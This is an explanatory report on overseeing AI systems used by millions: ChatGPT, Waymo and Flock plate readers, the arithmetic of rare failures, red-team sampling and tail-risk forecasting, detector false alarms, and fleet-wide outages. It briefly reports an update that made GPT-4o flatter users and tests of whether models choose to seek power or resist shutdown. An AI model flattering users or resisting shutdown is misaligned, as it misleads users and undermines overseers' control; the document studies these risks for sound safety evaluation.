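# Oversight of AI systems used by millions of people

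## Three kinds of AI system that reach millions of people

Oversight of an AI system consists of four jobs: knowing what the system does, judging whether that is acceptable, being able to change it, and answering for the harm it causes. When a system serves a single office, one manager can do all four. A large-scale deployment is an AI system in live use that acts on millions of people, whether or not they chose to use it. Companies, regulators, police departments, courts and outside researchers share the oversight of these deployments, and each has only a partial view.

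AI systems that reach millions of people have little in common technically. ChatGPT is a chatbot, Waymo is a driverless taxi service, and Flock Safety sells cameras that read licence plates. For oversight, the most important difference is who acts on the output. The user usually acts on ChatGPT's output, while a Waymo car acts by itself. A Flock camera sends its result to a police officer, who may be miles away.

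### ChatGPT

The San Francisco company OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. A person types, speaks or uploads something, and the system combines this with the earlier conversation and standing instructions from OpenAI that the user does not normally see. A language model (a program that has learned from a huge body of text to predict what comes next) then writes a reply, one fragment of a word at a time. In effect, the system decides which facts to include, whether to agree, whether to refuse and how certain to sound. Usually, nothing further happens until the user acts on the reply, such as by sending a letter it drafted or skipping a doctor's appointment.

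The ordinary case is becoming less common, though. At its developer conference in September 2026, OpenAI introduced "agents that can take on ongoing responsibilities", which keep working on a task instead of stopping after one answer. It also sells ChatGPT Work, which, CTV News reported in summer 2026, lets users reach outside applications. An agent can leave a person little or no time to read the answer and decide what to do.

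OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports that ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, up by a third from the 900 million reported in late February. This is OpenAI's own figure, and how to count users is legally disputed. More than 100 million people pay for the service, according to a Bloomberg report cited in DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (December 2026). Most people use ChatGPT through its app or website, many of them at work. OpenAI's models also run inside other companies' products, where customers may not know whose model they are using.

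### Waymo

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, carries paying passengers in cars with nobody at the wheel. The system takes in readings from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses), a detailed map, and the destination the rider enters in an app. The driving software decides where the car goes, how fast, when to give way and when to stop, and the car acts on those decisions without a person approving them. If the software needs help with a situation, it can send questions to staff elsewhere, which is called remote assistance, but the software still does the driving.

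Safety filings provide the best current figure for Waymo's fleet. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports 4,488 vehicles in November 2026, apparently every driverless Waymo in the United States. Five months earlier, a recall letter from NHTSA (2026), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, listed 3,871. That letter covered only Waymo's fifth-generation driving system, while the November count also includes the sixth, so the two numbers are at best a rough guide to growth.

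Waymo says its cars make more than half a million trips a week on surface streets (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*), which works out to about sixteen trips per vehicle per day. Waymo's *2025 year in review* (2025) reports over 14 million trips in 2025 up to December, more than triple the year before.

Waymo has fewer riders than trips, because regular riders account for many of the trips. It has far fewer riders than ChatGPT has users, and its riders alone might not number in the millions in any given month. But an ordinary person is far more likely to encounter a Waymo on the street than to ride in one, and the service does reach millions when pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers are counted.

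### Flock Safety

Flock Safety, based in Atlanta, sells automated licence plate readers, roadside cameras that photograph passing vehicles and turn their plates into searchable records. Each record holds the plate, the place, the time and the vehicle's characteristics, which include make, model and colour (Fortune, 2026). Flock's cameras record every vehicle that passes, unlike red-light cameras, which fire when somebody breaks a rule (Washington Examiner, *Flock CEO outlines policy changes after uproar over ‘surveillance’ network*).

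Flock's system reads the characters in an image, compares them with a list of wanted vehicles, and alerts the police if they match. Officers can also search for a car days after it went by, sometimes through another town's cameras. According to Watford (2026), reporting for the news service Stateline, Flock says that an alert is a lead for investigators and that officers should check the plate by eye before they act on it. The officer decides whether to stop the car. The software decides very little, but its alerts can matter a good deal, because an alert that a car is linked to a killing shapes what an officer expects to find.

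Flock says its network has over 120,000 cameras in 49 states. An independent count roughly supports this. DeFlock The USA's *Flock's Camera Count Was Roughly Right* (2026) used an outside researcher's dataset to count 123,638 cameras in service, although the campaign site opposes the cameras and would have reason to publish a larger number. A higher figure had included devices that were never built. About 7,000 law enforcement agencies use the network, according to The Star's *Flock announces privacy updates to its car-tracking cameras* (2026). The number of scans is harder to confirm. The total in DeFlock The USA's *20 Billion Scans a Month* (2026) would mean around 5,500 scans per camera per day, which is believable for a busy road, and close to sixty scans a month for every resident of the country.

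Police use the records to trace suspects, stolen cars and missing people. Flock told Axios, for *Behind the massive blowback against Flock cameras* (2026), that its products had aided about a million investigations in the previous year and helped find about 10,000 missing people. Pole-mounted cameras record drivers as they pass, without requiring them to open an account or accept terms, and most drivers probably never notice. *Flock Cameras Are Tracking More Than License Plates* (Hively, 2026) describes products that detect pedestrians and film from drones. The campaigners' camera count also found 15,807 acoustic sensors, which detect sounds such as gunfire.

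### People who chose the system and people who did not

The term "user" is imprecise for these systems. Some people choose a system, others use it because an employer or a companion chose it for them, and a third group never uses it but is still affected by it.

| System | People who choose it | People who use it without much choice | People it affects who are not users |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Someone who opens the app at home | An employee whose firm has made it part of the job | A job applicant whose CV a recruiter pastes into it |
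| Waymo | A rider who orders a car | A passenger whose friend ordered the car | Pedestrians, cyclists, other drivers, road workers |
| Flock Safety | A city council or police chief who signs the contract | An officer whose department relies on it | Anyone who drives past a camera |

The last column corresponds to what *Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024) calls "affected people". People can be affected directly, such as by discrimination at a job interview, or indirectly, when an AI product changes their surroundings or their access to material resources. The applicant in the table is similar to one of the paper's examples. It says that by 2024 recruiters were already trusting a chatbot model to screen CVs and might reject people because of their names.

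People in the middle column are hard to count. OpenAI reported more than nine million paying business users in February 2026, but that figure doesn't separate those who had asked their employer for ChatGPT from those who were given it without asking.

The proportion of users to people affected varies enormously between systems. Nearly everyone ChatGPT acts on directly has at least opened it. Flock's users are a few thousand agencies, while the people in its records are more or less the driving population. The groups also have different ways to object or opt out. A ChatGPT subscriber can cancel, and an employee can raise concerns with a manager. A driver who dislikes the cameras has to change routes, give up driving or persuade the city to end its contract, as campaigners have done in dozens of places.

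### Developer, operator and alignment

The developer of a system builds it, and the operator runs it for the public. Waymo does both. In a letter to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses passenger services in the state, Waymo describes the vehicles, the ride app and the authority to carry passengers as its own. OpenAI both develops and operates ChatGPT. When another firm builds a customer service assistant on an OpenAI model, OpenAI is the developer of the model and that firm is the operator of the assistant.

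Flock Safety is a developer whose customers are the operators. According to Rankin and Lauer (2026), in *Flock Safety says it will totally be better*, the company holds that its customers own the data that the cameras record. Customers also decide how long to keep it. Police were the operators in a Wisconsin case from August 2026, when Brookfield officers stopped a woman at gunpoint after a Flock alert tied her car to a homicide. Milwaukee police later explained that one of their employees had failed to remove an outdated alert from the system. In Watford's account, the camera flagged a plate that was still on the list, and two police departments were responsible for the rest of what happened. But the roles of developer and operator overlap, because Flock can impose rules on every customer at once, which a company that only sold cameras could not do. In August 2026, it made a tool for auditing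 searches compulsory.

Alignment is how far a system's behaviour matches what its makers, its users and the people it affects want from it. Many researchers use the word more narrowly, to mean matching the intentions of the developer or the user. On 6 November 2026, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, and drove briefly onto the shoulder. The police wanted every vehicle to stay behind them. Waymo did not want its car on the shoulder, and a passenger, if there was one, probably didn't either. This case is easy to judge because the behaviour went against everyone's wishes.

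Cases are harder when the wishes conflict. A plate reader that never misread a plate would give the police exactly what they want, but it would do nothing for a driver who objects to having innocent journeys kept on file. Better engineering cannot settle that disagreement, because the driver objects to the system even when it works correctly.

### The four jobs in practice

Stein and Dunlop argue that it is impossible to learn everything an AI system does before its release, because performance may change when people use the system in a new setting or connect it to other tools, and because some effects show up only across a society. They sort the missing information into who uses a system, how they use it and what harm follows. This information is spread across different parties. For example, a developer may have the logs of every conversation but not know what a user did afterwards.

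Judging an AI system is a separate job from establishing the facts about it, because the facts rarely settle the judgment. Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, but in November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decided that the company's freeway driving was an imminent hazard because its cars kept entering active construction zones. The two statements are compatible, since the first is an average over all driving and the second is about one kind of road and the people who work on it. Someone still had to decide whether the good average made the freeway risk acceptable, and the DMV decided that it did not.

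The developer usually has the power to change a system. The DMV could forbid freeway driving in California, but it could not rewrite the software, and its order did not apply in other states. Waymo itself paused freeway rides in every city it serves and then filed a recall.

Answering for harm means explaining it, compensating the people harmed and, where the law provides for it, facing a penalty. Waymo says nobody was hurt in the freeway incidents, so they largely did not test this. In the Wisconsin stop, which did, the driver got an explanation from a different police department than the one whose officers had pointed guns at her.

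### From one office to a billion people

Suppose 200 people in an insurance office each use an AI tool to draft ten letters a day, or 2,000 in total. If they spend a minute reading each of their own drafts, reviewing them all takes each person ten minutes a day. The staff know the business well enough to tell wrong answers from right ones. They also talk to each other, so two people who get the same odd sentence will soon find out, and whoever can switch the tool off works in the same building. The office does all four jobs of oversight without needing to label them as such.

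ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users. If each received only one reply a week, which is far below actual use, reading every reply for ten seconds would take 3.3 million hours, or the full working week of about 83,000 people. Ten seconds is also far too short to check a tax calculation or an answer about a child's fever. Users read their own replies, but many asked because they did not know the answer, and none can see what the system told anyone else. At their reported volume, Flock's cameras make more than 7,000 scans a second, and people will look at almost none of them. Overseers of systems this large have to rely on samples, automatic checks and complaints.

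## How rare errors add up across a large population

An error too rare for any tester to see can still happen thousands of times a day in a system as large as ChatGPT. When dangerous messages are rare, a detector that catches 99% of them can be wrong about nearly everything it flags.

### Expected failures

The expected number of failures is the number of uses multiplied by the failure rate, which is the share of uses in which a given error occurs. For ChatGPT, one use is one message. *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, a United Nations University summary of research by Harvard, Duke and OpenAI, puts ChatGPT's traffic at about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025. Feedough's *OpenAI statistics* gives three billion for August 2025, across all of OpenAI's products.

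OpenAI does not seem to have published a newer daily message total, and today's is probably higher. Weekly users have grown from about 700 million to 1.2 billion since mid-2025, and OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* reports that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than when they started. Three billion messages a day is therefore a cautious round number, and at that volume an error that occurs once in a million messages happens about 3,000 times a day.

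At the same failure rate, Flock's cameras would produce about 670 errors a day from their reported 20 billion scans a month, and Waymo's half a million weekly trips would produce one error every two weeks. These rates are not really comparable, because a car makes thousands of decisions in one trip, while a scan is a single photograph. A failure rate means little unless it specifies what is being counted, such as trips, decisions or scans.

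The expected number of failures differs from the chance of seeing at least one. A service with a million queries a day and a one-in-a-million error rate will average one failure a day, but the chance of at least one on a given day is 63%. The formula for that chance is 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is the failure rate and n is the number of queries. In a footnote, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) approximates it by n × p, which is the expected number of failures. The approximation works only when n × p is well below one.

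If ChatGPT's failures were independent of each other, the daily count would rarely differ from 3,000 by more than about 110. But real failures share causes, such as a bad update or a news story that leads many people to ask the chatbot the same question. These shared causes will make some days far worse than others, even though the average stays the same.

The failure rate also depends on what people ask and how they word it. Angell and colleagues took 309 harmful requests, had another model reword each one 25 times without tricks to get round the safeguards, and estimated how often several small open models would answer harmfully. Rewording alone could change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one question about demeaning people because of their gender, the estimate for Microsoft's Phi-4 model rose from about five in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand with the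 worst rewording. A rate of one in a million for a whole chatbot is therefore an average over prompts that are almost perfectly safe and others that regularly go wrong.

### What a clean test can rule out

Suppose a model makes a certain error on one in a million prompts, and its developer tests it on 10,000 prompts. The chance that the error shows up at least once is 1 − 0.999999^10,000, or about 1%. About 99 in 100 developers running this test would therefore miss the error. If the released model then received 3 billion prompts a day, it would make the error about 3,000 times a day.

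A clean test does still put a ceiling on the failure rate. If the true rate is p, the chance that n independent tests all pass is (1 − p)^n. The usual convention is to find the p that makes this chance 5%, since any higher rate would make a clean run even less likely:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so n × p ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If n tests produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. For 10,000 tests without a failure, the bound is 0.03%. At three billion messages a day, that allows up to 900,000 failures a day, though the true number may well be zero.

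The upper limit on daily failures is three times the number of daily uses divided by the number of tests. To lower that limit to one failure a day, OpenAI would need nine billion tests without a failure, equal to three full days of ChatGPT traffic. The same rule explains why it takes so many miles to prove that a driverless car is safe.

The rule also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. Ten thousand prompts that a script generated from fifty templates may be worth little more than fifty tests. Developers also often make tests harder than real use on purpose. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that a new version of GPT-5 gave the desired response in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. Multiplying the other 9% by the number of such conversations on ChatGPT would give a wrong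 estimate of failures, because OpenAI picked test cases that were likely to go wrong. The company warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic.

Trying each prompt only once can also miss harmful answers, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five small open models. When they took only the answer that each model's standard settings favoured, Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Phi-4, the figure rose from 1% to 27%.

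However, an automatic judge marked those answers, and 10,000 attempts at a request give it 10,000 chances to make a mistake. A judge that mislabeled one in 10,000 harmless answers as harmful would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests, even if the model never gave a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make mistakes. Their experiment is good evidence that a single harmless answer proves little, but the 74% figure could be too high.

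Some methods need fewer samples. Angell and colleagues make a deliberately unsafe version of a model by adjusting its internal activity, collect harmful answers from that version, and then correct for the difference, so that an answer the unsafe version gives a thousand times as often as the original counts as only a thousandth. The method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate a chance of around one in 10,000. But it requires access to the model's internals, which outsiders don't have for ChatGPT.

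*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate how often a model behaves in rare ways, using only its answers. The method splits a rare event into a chain of more common ones by estimating how often an answer is somewhat bad, how often a somewhat bad answer is worse, and so on. Four steps that each have a one in ten chance give a combined chance of one in 10,000. As few as 200 queries could be enough to estimate how often a model produced extremely long answers, which are expensive but hardly dangerous. The prompts come from a mathematical procedure instead of from users, and the researchers say that the results do not estimate how common the behaviour is in real use.

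### Extrapolating from the worst cases in a test

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict failures in a large deployment from a test that had not produced any. They measured each prompt's "elicitation probability", which is how likely it is to produce a bad answer, whereas an ordinary test records only whether an answer was bad. Two prompts may both get a harmless answer on the first try, even if one would produce a harmful answer once in a hundred tries and the other once in a billion. Prompts with higher probabilities often account for much of the risk, so the method uses the few highest probabilities in the test and how quickly the maximum rises as more prompts are tested.

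Some invented numbers show how it works. In a test of 1,000 prompts, suppose the worst has an elicitation probability of one in 10,000, or 10^−4, and the tenth worst has one in a million, or 10^−6. The tenth worst of 1,000 is roughly what the worst of 100 would look like. A sample ten times larger has therefore shrunk the exponent from 6 to 4, a factor of two-thirds. The method assumes that every further tenfold increase shrinks it by the same factor:

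| Number of prompts | Exponent | Elicitation probability of the worst prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.19 | 6.5% |

Each prompt gets a score of −log(−log p), where p is its elicitation probability, and the worst (highest) score among n prompts rises in a straight line with log n. Jones and colleagues fit that line to the ten highest scores in the test. They justify this with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with extremes such as record floods. The theory shows that, under fairly general conditions, the largest values in a sample follow one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel type, partly because it fits how language models improve with more training.

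The line can be used to forecast three quantities. Worst-query risk is the elicitation probability of the worst prompt in the deployment. Behaviour frequency is the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold, such as 50%. Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one bad answer when every prompt gets one answer. It can be high even if no single prompt is very dangerous. If 100,000 prompts each have a one-in-100,000 chance of a bad answer, the aggregate risk is 63%.

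For the main experiment, a model wrote up to 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 of them to forecast the risk from the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000, mainly on versions of Anthropic's Claude 3 and 3.5. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, against about 250 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. If the 72% and the average cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by more than three orders of magnitude on average, which is a large error for a release decision. The method underestimated the risk, the more dangerous error, in 34% of cases, against 72% for the simpler method.

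It did better on a second task, which used multiple-choice questions to test whether different standing instructions made a model choose to seek power or resist shutdown. Its average error in the worst-case probability was five percentage points, compared with twelve for the bell curve.

All of this assumes that people will ask the same kinds of thing after release as in the test. But attackers change their approach when one fails, and ordinary users find new uses for a model. Deployment simulation, which replays past real conversations through an unreleased model, makes the test more realistic, but Eshra and colleagues point out that it loses precision once an event is rare enough. Going from 1,000 prompts to three billion messages also means extrapolating across about six and a half orders of magnitude, and Jones and colleagues never forecast more than three beyond the test. They expect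 the line to continue, but a line fitted to ten points could be far off at that distance.

They also relied mostly on a proxy, the chance that a model would produce one particular sentence, because it takes little compute to calculate. Angell and colleagues replaced this with their own estimates of harmful answers and found that the forecasts still worked. However, they used 30% of 7,725 reworded prompts to predict the other 70%, so the "deployment" was only a little over twice as large as the test.

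### Why most alerts about rare events are false

Once a system is live, its operator can search real traffic for the rare events that testing missed. It usually does this with an automatic detector, and the detector makes mistakes of its own. Alert precision is the share of alerts that are correct. It depends on the base rate b (how common the dangerous messages are), the detection rate d (the share of them that the detector flags) and the false alarm rate f (the share of harmless messages that it flags by mistake). Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives:

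alert precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

If one in 100,000 messages is dangerous, ten million messages contain 100 dangerous ones. A detector that catches 99% of dangerous messages and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones would find 99 of them, but it would also flag about 10,000 harmless messages. Only 99 of its roughly 10,100 alerts, or about 1%, would be correct.

The precision would be the same for a chatbot with a thousandth of the traffic, or for a plate reader with similar error rates scanning for a few wanted cars. But the number of alerts grows with traffic, and at three billion messages a day, this detector would raise three million false alerts a day.

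Finding the last 1% of dangerous messages would hardly change the precision, but reducing false alarms would raise it. For half of all alerts to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall a hundredfold, to about one in 100,000. Another option is to send every flagged message to a second detector. About 1% of those messages are dangerous, a much higher base rate than in the original traffic, so a second detector with the same error rates would raise precision to 91%. This assumes that the two detectors' errors are independent, but if the first wrongly flags a dark joke, the second may well flag it too.

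An operator can also make a detector stricter about what it flags, but it will then miss more real cases. OpenAI describes this trade-off and says it has to tolerate some false positives to find a useful share of unsafe conversations. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports missed cases. Its testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and the parents received no alerts. OpenAI disputes the findings, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026).

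### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of the share of ChatGPT users who show signs of each of three kinds of trouble in a given week. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* converted two of these shares into numbers of people, using the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had at the time. The table converts all three, using both that figure and today's 1.2 billion.

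| Sign | Share of weekly users | People at 800 million users | People at 1.2 billion users | Share of messages | Messages a day, at three billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 840,000 | 0.01% | 300,000 |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million | 0.05% | 1.5 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million | 0.03% | 900,000 |

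One person can show more than one sign, so adding up the rows would count some people twice. For suicide, the share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

The column for 1.2 billion users is based on the original shares, which may have changed since. OpenAI said its estimates could change materially as its methods and users changed, and it does not appear to have published new ones. OpenAI's *Update on mental health related work* describes new tests of the model that simulate long conversations about mental health, but these tests do not measure how many users are in distress.

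False alarms make the shares hard to measure. Suppose 0.01% of messages show signs of psychosis or mania, and a detector with the error rates above counts them. It would flag about 0.11% of messages, so without a correction for false alarms, the estimate would be eleven times the true share. OpenAI says that small differences in measurement can significantly affect numbers this low, and it has not published the error rates an outsider would need to check its figures.

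Even if the shares are exactly right, they describe the state of ChatGPT's users, not harm it has done to them. Distress exists in every society, as OpenAI points out, and a service with a billion users will have many who are suicidal whatever the chatbot does. To find out whether ChatGPT makes things worse, researchers would have to compare these people with similar people who do not use it, or estimate how they would have fared without it. Some of the 1.8 million may be better off for having had the conversation. Harm could also exceed these estimates, because a chatbot could hurt someone who never shows any of these signs. Emotional attachment comes closest to an effect of the product, since nobody can be attached to ChatGPT without using it, but some people may have turned to it because they were already lonely.

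A count of bad replies would be more useful, but OpenAI gives only relative changes. It says an update cut replies that fell short of its standards by about 65% in conversations about suicide and severe mental illness, and by about 80% in those about emotional reliance. If 20% of replies to the 1.5 million daily messages about suicide fell short before the update, 7% still do, or 105,000 a day. If 1% fell short before, about 5,000 a day still do. Both totals are consistent with what OpenAI has published. What counts as a bad reply is also uncertain, because the clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

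### When the rate is enough and when the number matters

Numbers like 1.8 million are easy to misuse. If ChatGPT's user base doubles, its failures double, but so do its useful answers, and the odds for each user stay the same. By this argument, the number of users doesn't affect whether a chatbot is good for people, and all that matters is whether it fails less often than whatever they would use instead.

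For most errors, the error rate matters more than the total number of errors. When ChatGPT gives someone the wrong oven temperature and their cake burns, that same person also got a good recipe from it last week, and the number of other people's cakes that burned doesn't affect them. A large user base can even make errors easier to find and fix. On a service with 10,000 messages a day, a one-in-a-million error would appear about once every 100 days. OpenAI could expect three a day in a random 0.1% of its traffic and, if it could recognise them, could then fix the problem for everyone.

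The argument is weaker when somebody has to respond to each case. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* announced that adults could nominate someone for the company to notify if they seemed at serious risk of harming themselves. A small team of trained people reviews every case before a notification goes out, aiming to do so in under an hour. If 1% of the 1.8 million people in the table had nominated someone and each led to one review a week, the team would get about 107 cases an hour. At ten minutes each, covering day and night would take around 75 full-time reviewers. If only a third of alerts were correct, reviewing enough of them to find the same number of real cases would take 225.

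OpenAI could hire reviewers in proportion to its users, and then the error rate alone would again be enough to judge whether they could keep up. It may not have done so. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages. Crisis lines and hospitals cannot count on growing as ChatGPT gains users.

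Irreversible harm is another exception, especially when it falls on people who never used the system. Suppose each message has a one-in-a-billion chance of producing an answer that gives someone the missing step for a biological weapon. A service with 10,000 messages a day would expect one such answer in about 270 years. With three billion messages a day, the chance of at least one on any given day is 95%. Most of those answers would lead to nothing, but small benefits to a billion users, such as better emails, would not compensate the victims of one that did. The damage also does not grow in proportion to use, because the first successful attack may cause most of it.

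An average error rate also doesn't show how failures are distributed among users. At three billion messages a day, a one-in-a-million error causes about 1.1 million failures a year. Spread evenly over 1.2 billion users, that is one failure a year for every 1,100 people, a risk most would reasonably accept. If the same failures all fell on the 0.15% of users who show signs of suicidal planning, there would be about six a year for every ten of them. Angell and colleagues' rewording experiment suggests that some concentration is likely, since people who habitually phrase things in a risky way would encounter the error far more often than everyone else.

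## When the whole system fails at once

Failures can cluster in time as well as among users. If 1,000 human drivers each make a bad mistake once in 1,000 days, a city gets about one such mistake a day and can plan for it. If 1,000 robotaxis run the same program and depend on the same servers, one fault can stop all of them in the same minute. Engineers call it a common-mode failure when many units fail together because of a shared cause. Chatbots can fail this way too. An update to OpenAI's GPT-4o model made ChatGPT flatter its users everywhere at once.

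### The same average with a different worst day

Two hypothetical fleets each have 1,000 cars, and every car has a one-in-1,000 chance of stalling on a given day. In the first fleet, the cars stall independently. In the second, a shared fault stalls every car on one day in 1,000, and the cars never stall otherwise. Both fleets average one stalled car a day, but the first would have ten or more stalled cars on the same day about once in 25,000 years, while the second would have all 1,000 stalled about once every three years.

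Real fleets fall somewhere in between. If p is each car's chance of stalling, n is the number of cars and ρ is the correlation between any two cars' failures, the variance of the daily count is:

n × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

With no correlation, the standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) is about one car. A correlation of 0.01 more than triples it, and a correlation of 1 raises it to 32 cars. Because the formula multiplies the correlation by the size of the fleet, a weak correlation that hardly matters in a fleet of ten can account for most of the variation in a fleet of thousands.

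Shared causes also make a clean record weaker evidence. The second fleet has a 69% chance of getting through a year without a stall. Its operator could then cite 365,000 car-days without a failure and use the rule of three to put the failure rate below one in 120,000, which is more than a hundred times too low. Because either all the cars stall or none do, the year contained only 365 independent tests.

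The average number of stalled cars is not enough to measure the harm, because each one can do more damage when many stall at once. A city that can easily tow one car a day may not be able to tow 1,000 at once, particularly if they are blocking the tow trucks. Human drivers aren't fully independent either, since snow or a blackout affects all of them, but they respond in different ways, and some will edge round an obstacle that others wait behind.

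### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But in some cases the software sent a request to remote assistance, and the car waited until a person confirmed it was safe to go.

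Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. The first traffic signals failed around noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 3 p.m., Waymo began returning cars to the depot because its own facilities were losing power. At about 5 p.m., the number of questions rose well above normal, and answers slowed. Some cars waiting for answers stood at dark intersections and added to the congestion. At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended the service and sped up its efforts to park the cars or call them back. Service resumed the next day, except where the power was still out.

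The jam may have made itself worse. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. Helping the second car in a line achieves nothing until the first one moves, so staff who handle each car separately can waste much of their effort. Smith was speculating about Waymo's system, but he thought poor handling of the queue could cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone.

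SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reported that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled. That figure almost certainly counts stops rather than cars, because Waymo's filing lists 829 cars in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Some of those stops were probably ordinary, such as waiting behind another stationary vehicle. Waymo says the car drove on by itself after over 96% of the stops, and the remainder is consistent with the city's count of 63 cars that people had to retrieve.

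A few cars did the most serious harm. According to SFCTA, at least three Waymos obstructed emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had started the blackout. City staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent 53 minutes on hold during one call, The Voice of San Francisco reported from a hearing in March 2026. The surge in requests from the cars had also slowed the hotline, so the city lost its means of reporting blocked streets when it needed it.

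Waymo said it had set up the confirmation checks "out of an abundance of caution during our early deployment" and was adapting them to its current scale. The checks would have taken little staff time when a few dozen cars occasionally needed an answer. Philip Koopman, who studies the safety of automated vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. But the software's rule for when to request a check created the demand that the staff could not meet, so the two kinds of failure are hard to separate. Koopman also said that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars started having problems. Waymo told the hearing that it had held off so that riders could finish their trips.

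### Why the backlog lasts

A comfortable staffing level can quickly become inadequate. Suppose, for example, that 1,000 cars each send one question an hour, and each answer takes a minute. That is 1,000 minutes of work an hour, enough to keep about 17 people busy, so an operator with 40 people on duty has more than twice what it needs. If all 1,000 cars ask at once, those 40 people need 25 minutes to clear the queue, and the average car waits about half that time.

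A blackout is worse than a single burst, because a car that gets its answer soon reaches another dark traffic light. Suppose each car drives for ten minutes between questions. The 40 staff can still release only 40 cars a minute, so each car gets a turn every 25 minutes and spends fifteen of those minutes standing still. At any moment about 600 of the 1,000 cars are stationary, and this continues until the lights come back or somebody changes the rule. About 91 staff would be enough to keep up. If the cars asked a tenth as often, ten staff would be enough.

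Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is one agent for every 43 cars, compared with one for every 25 in the example. That could still be enough if Waymo's cars request help less often or get quicker answers than those in the example, but nobody outside the company can check. For *Remote Back Seat Operators*, Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked seven developers of automated vehicles how often their remote staff intervene, and all seven refused to say.

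### The Wuhan stoppage

Apollo Go, run by the Chinese technology company Baidu, is China's largest robotaxi service. On 31 March 2026, its cars began stopping in the middle of roads in Wuhan, and police received the first reports from the public at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). At least 100 cars stopped, according to a traffic officer cited in Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Police recorded no injuries, although videos showed that other vehicles had hit some of the stopped cars from behind.

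One passenger, Lu Guanggu, was on an elevated section of a ring road when the car stopped. Lu's 20-minute journey took nearly two hours, according to *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026). Customer service did not answer. After about half an hour, the car played a recorded message giving a "network issue" as the cause. Lu could open the doors but stayed inside because traffic was passing close by.

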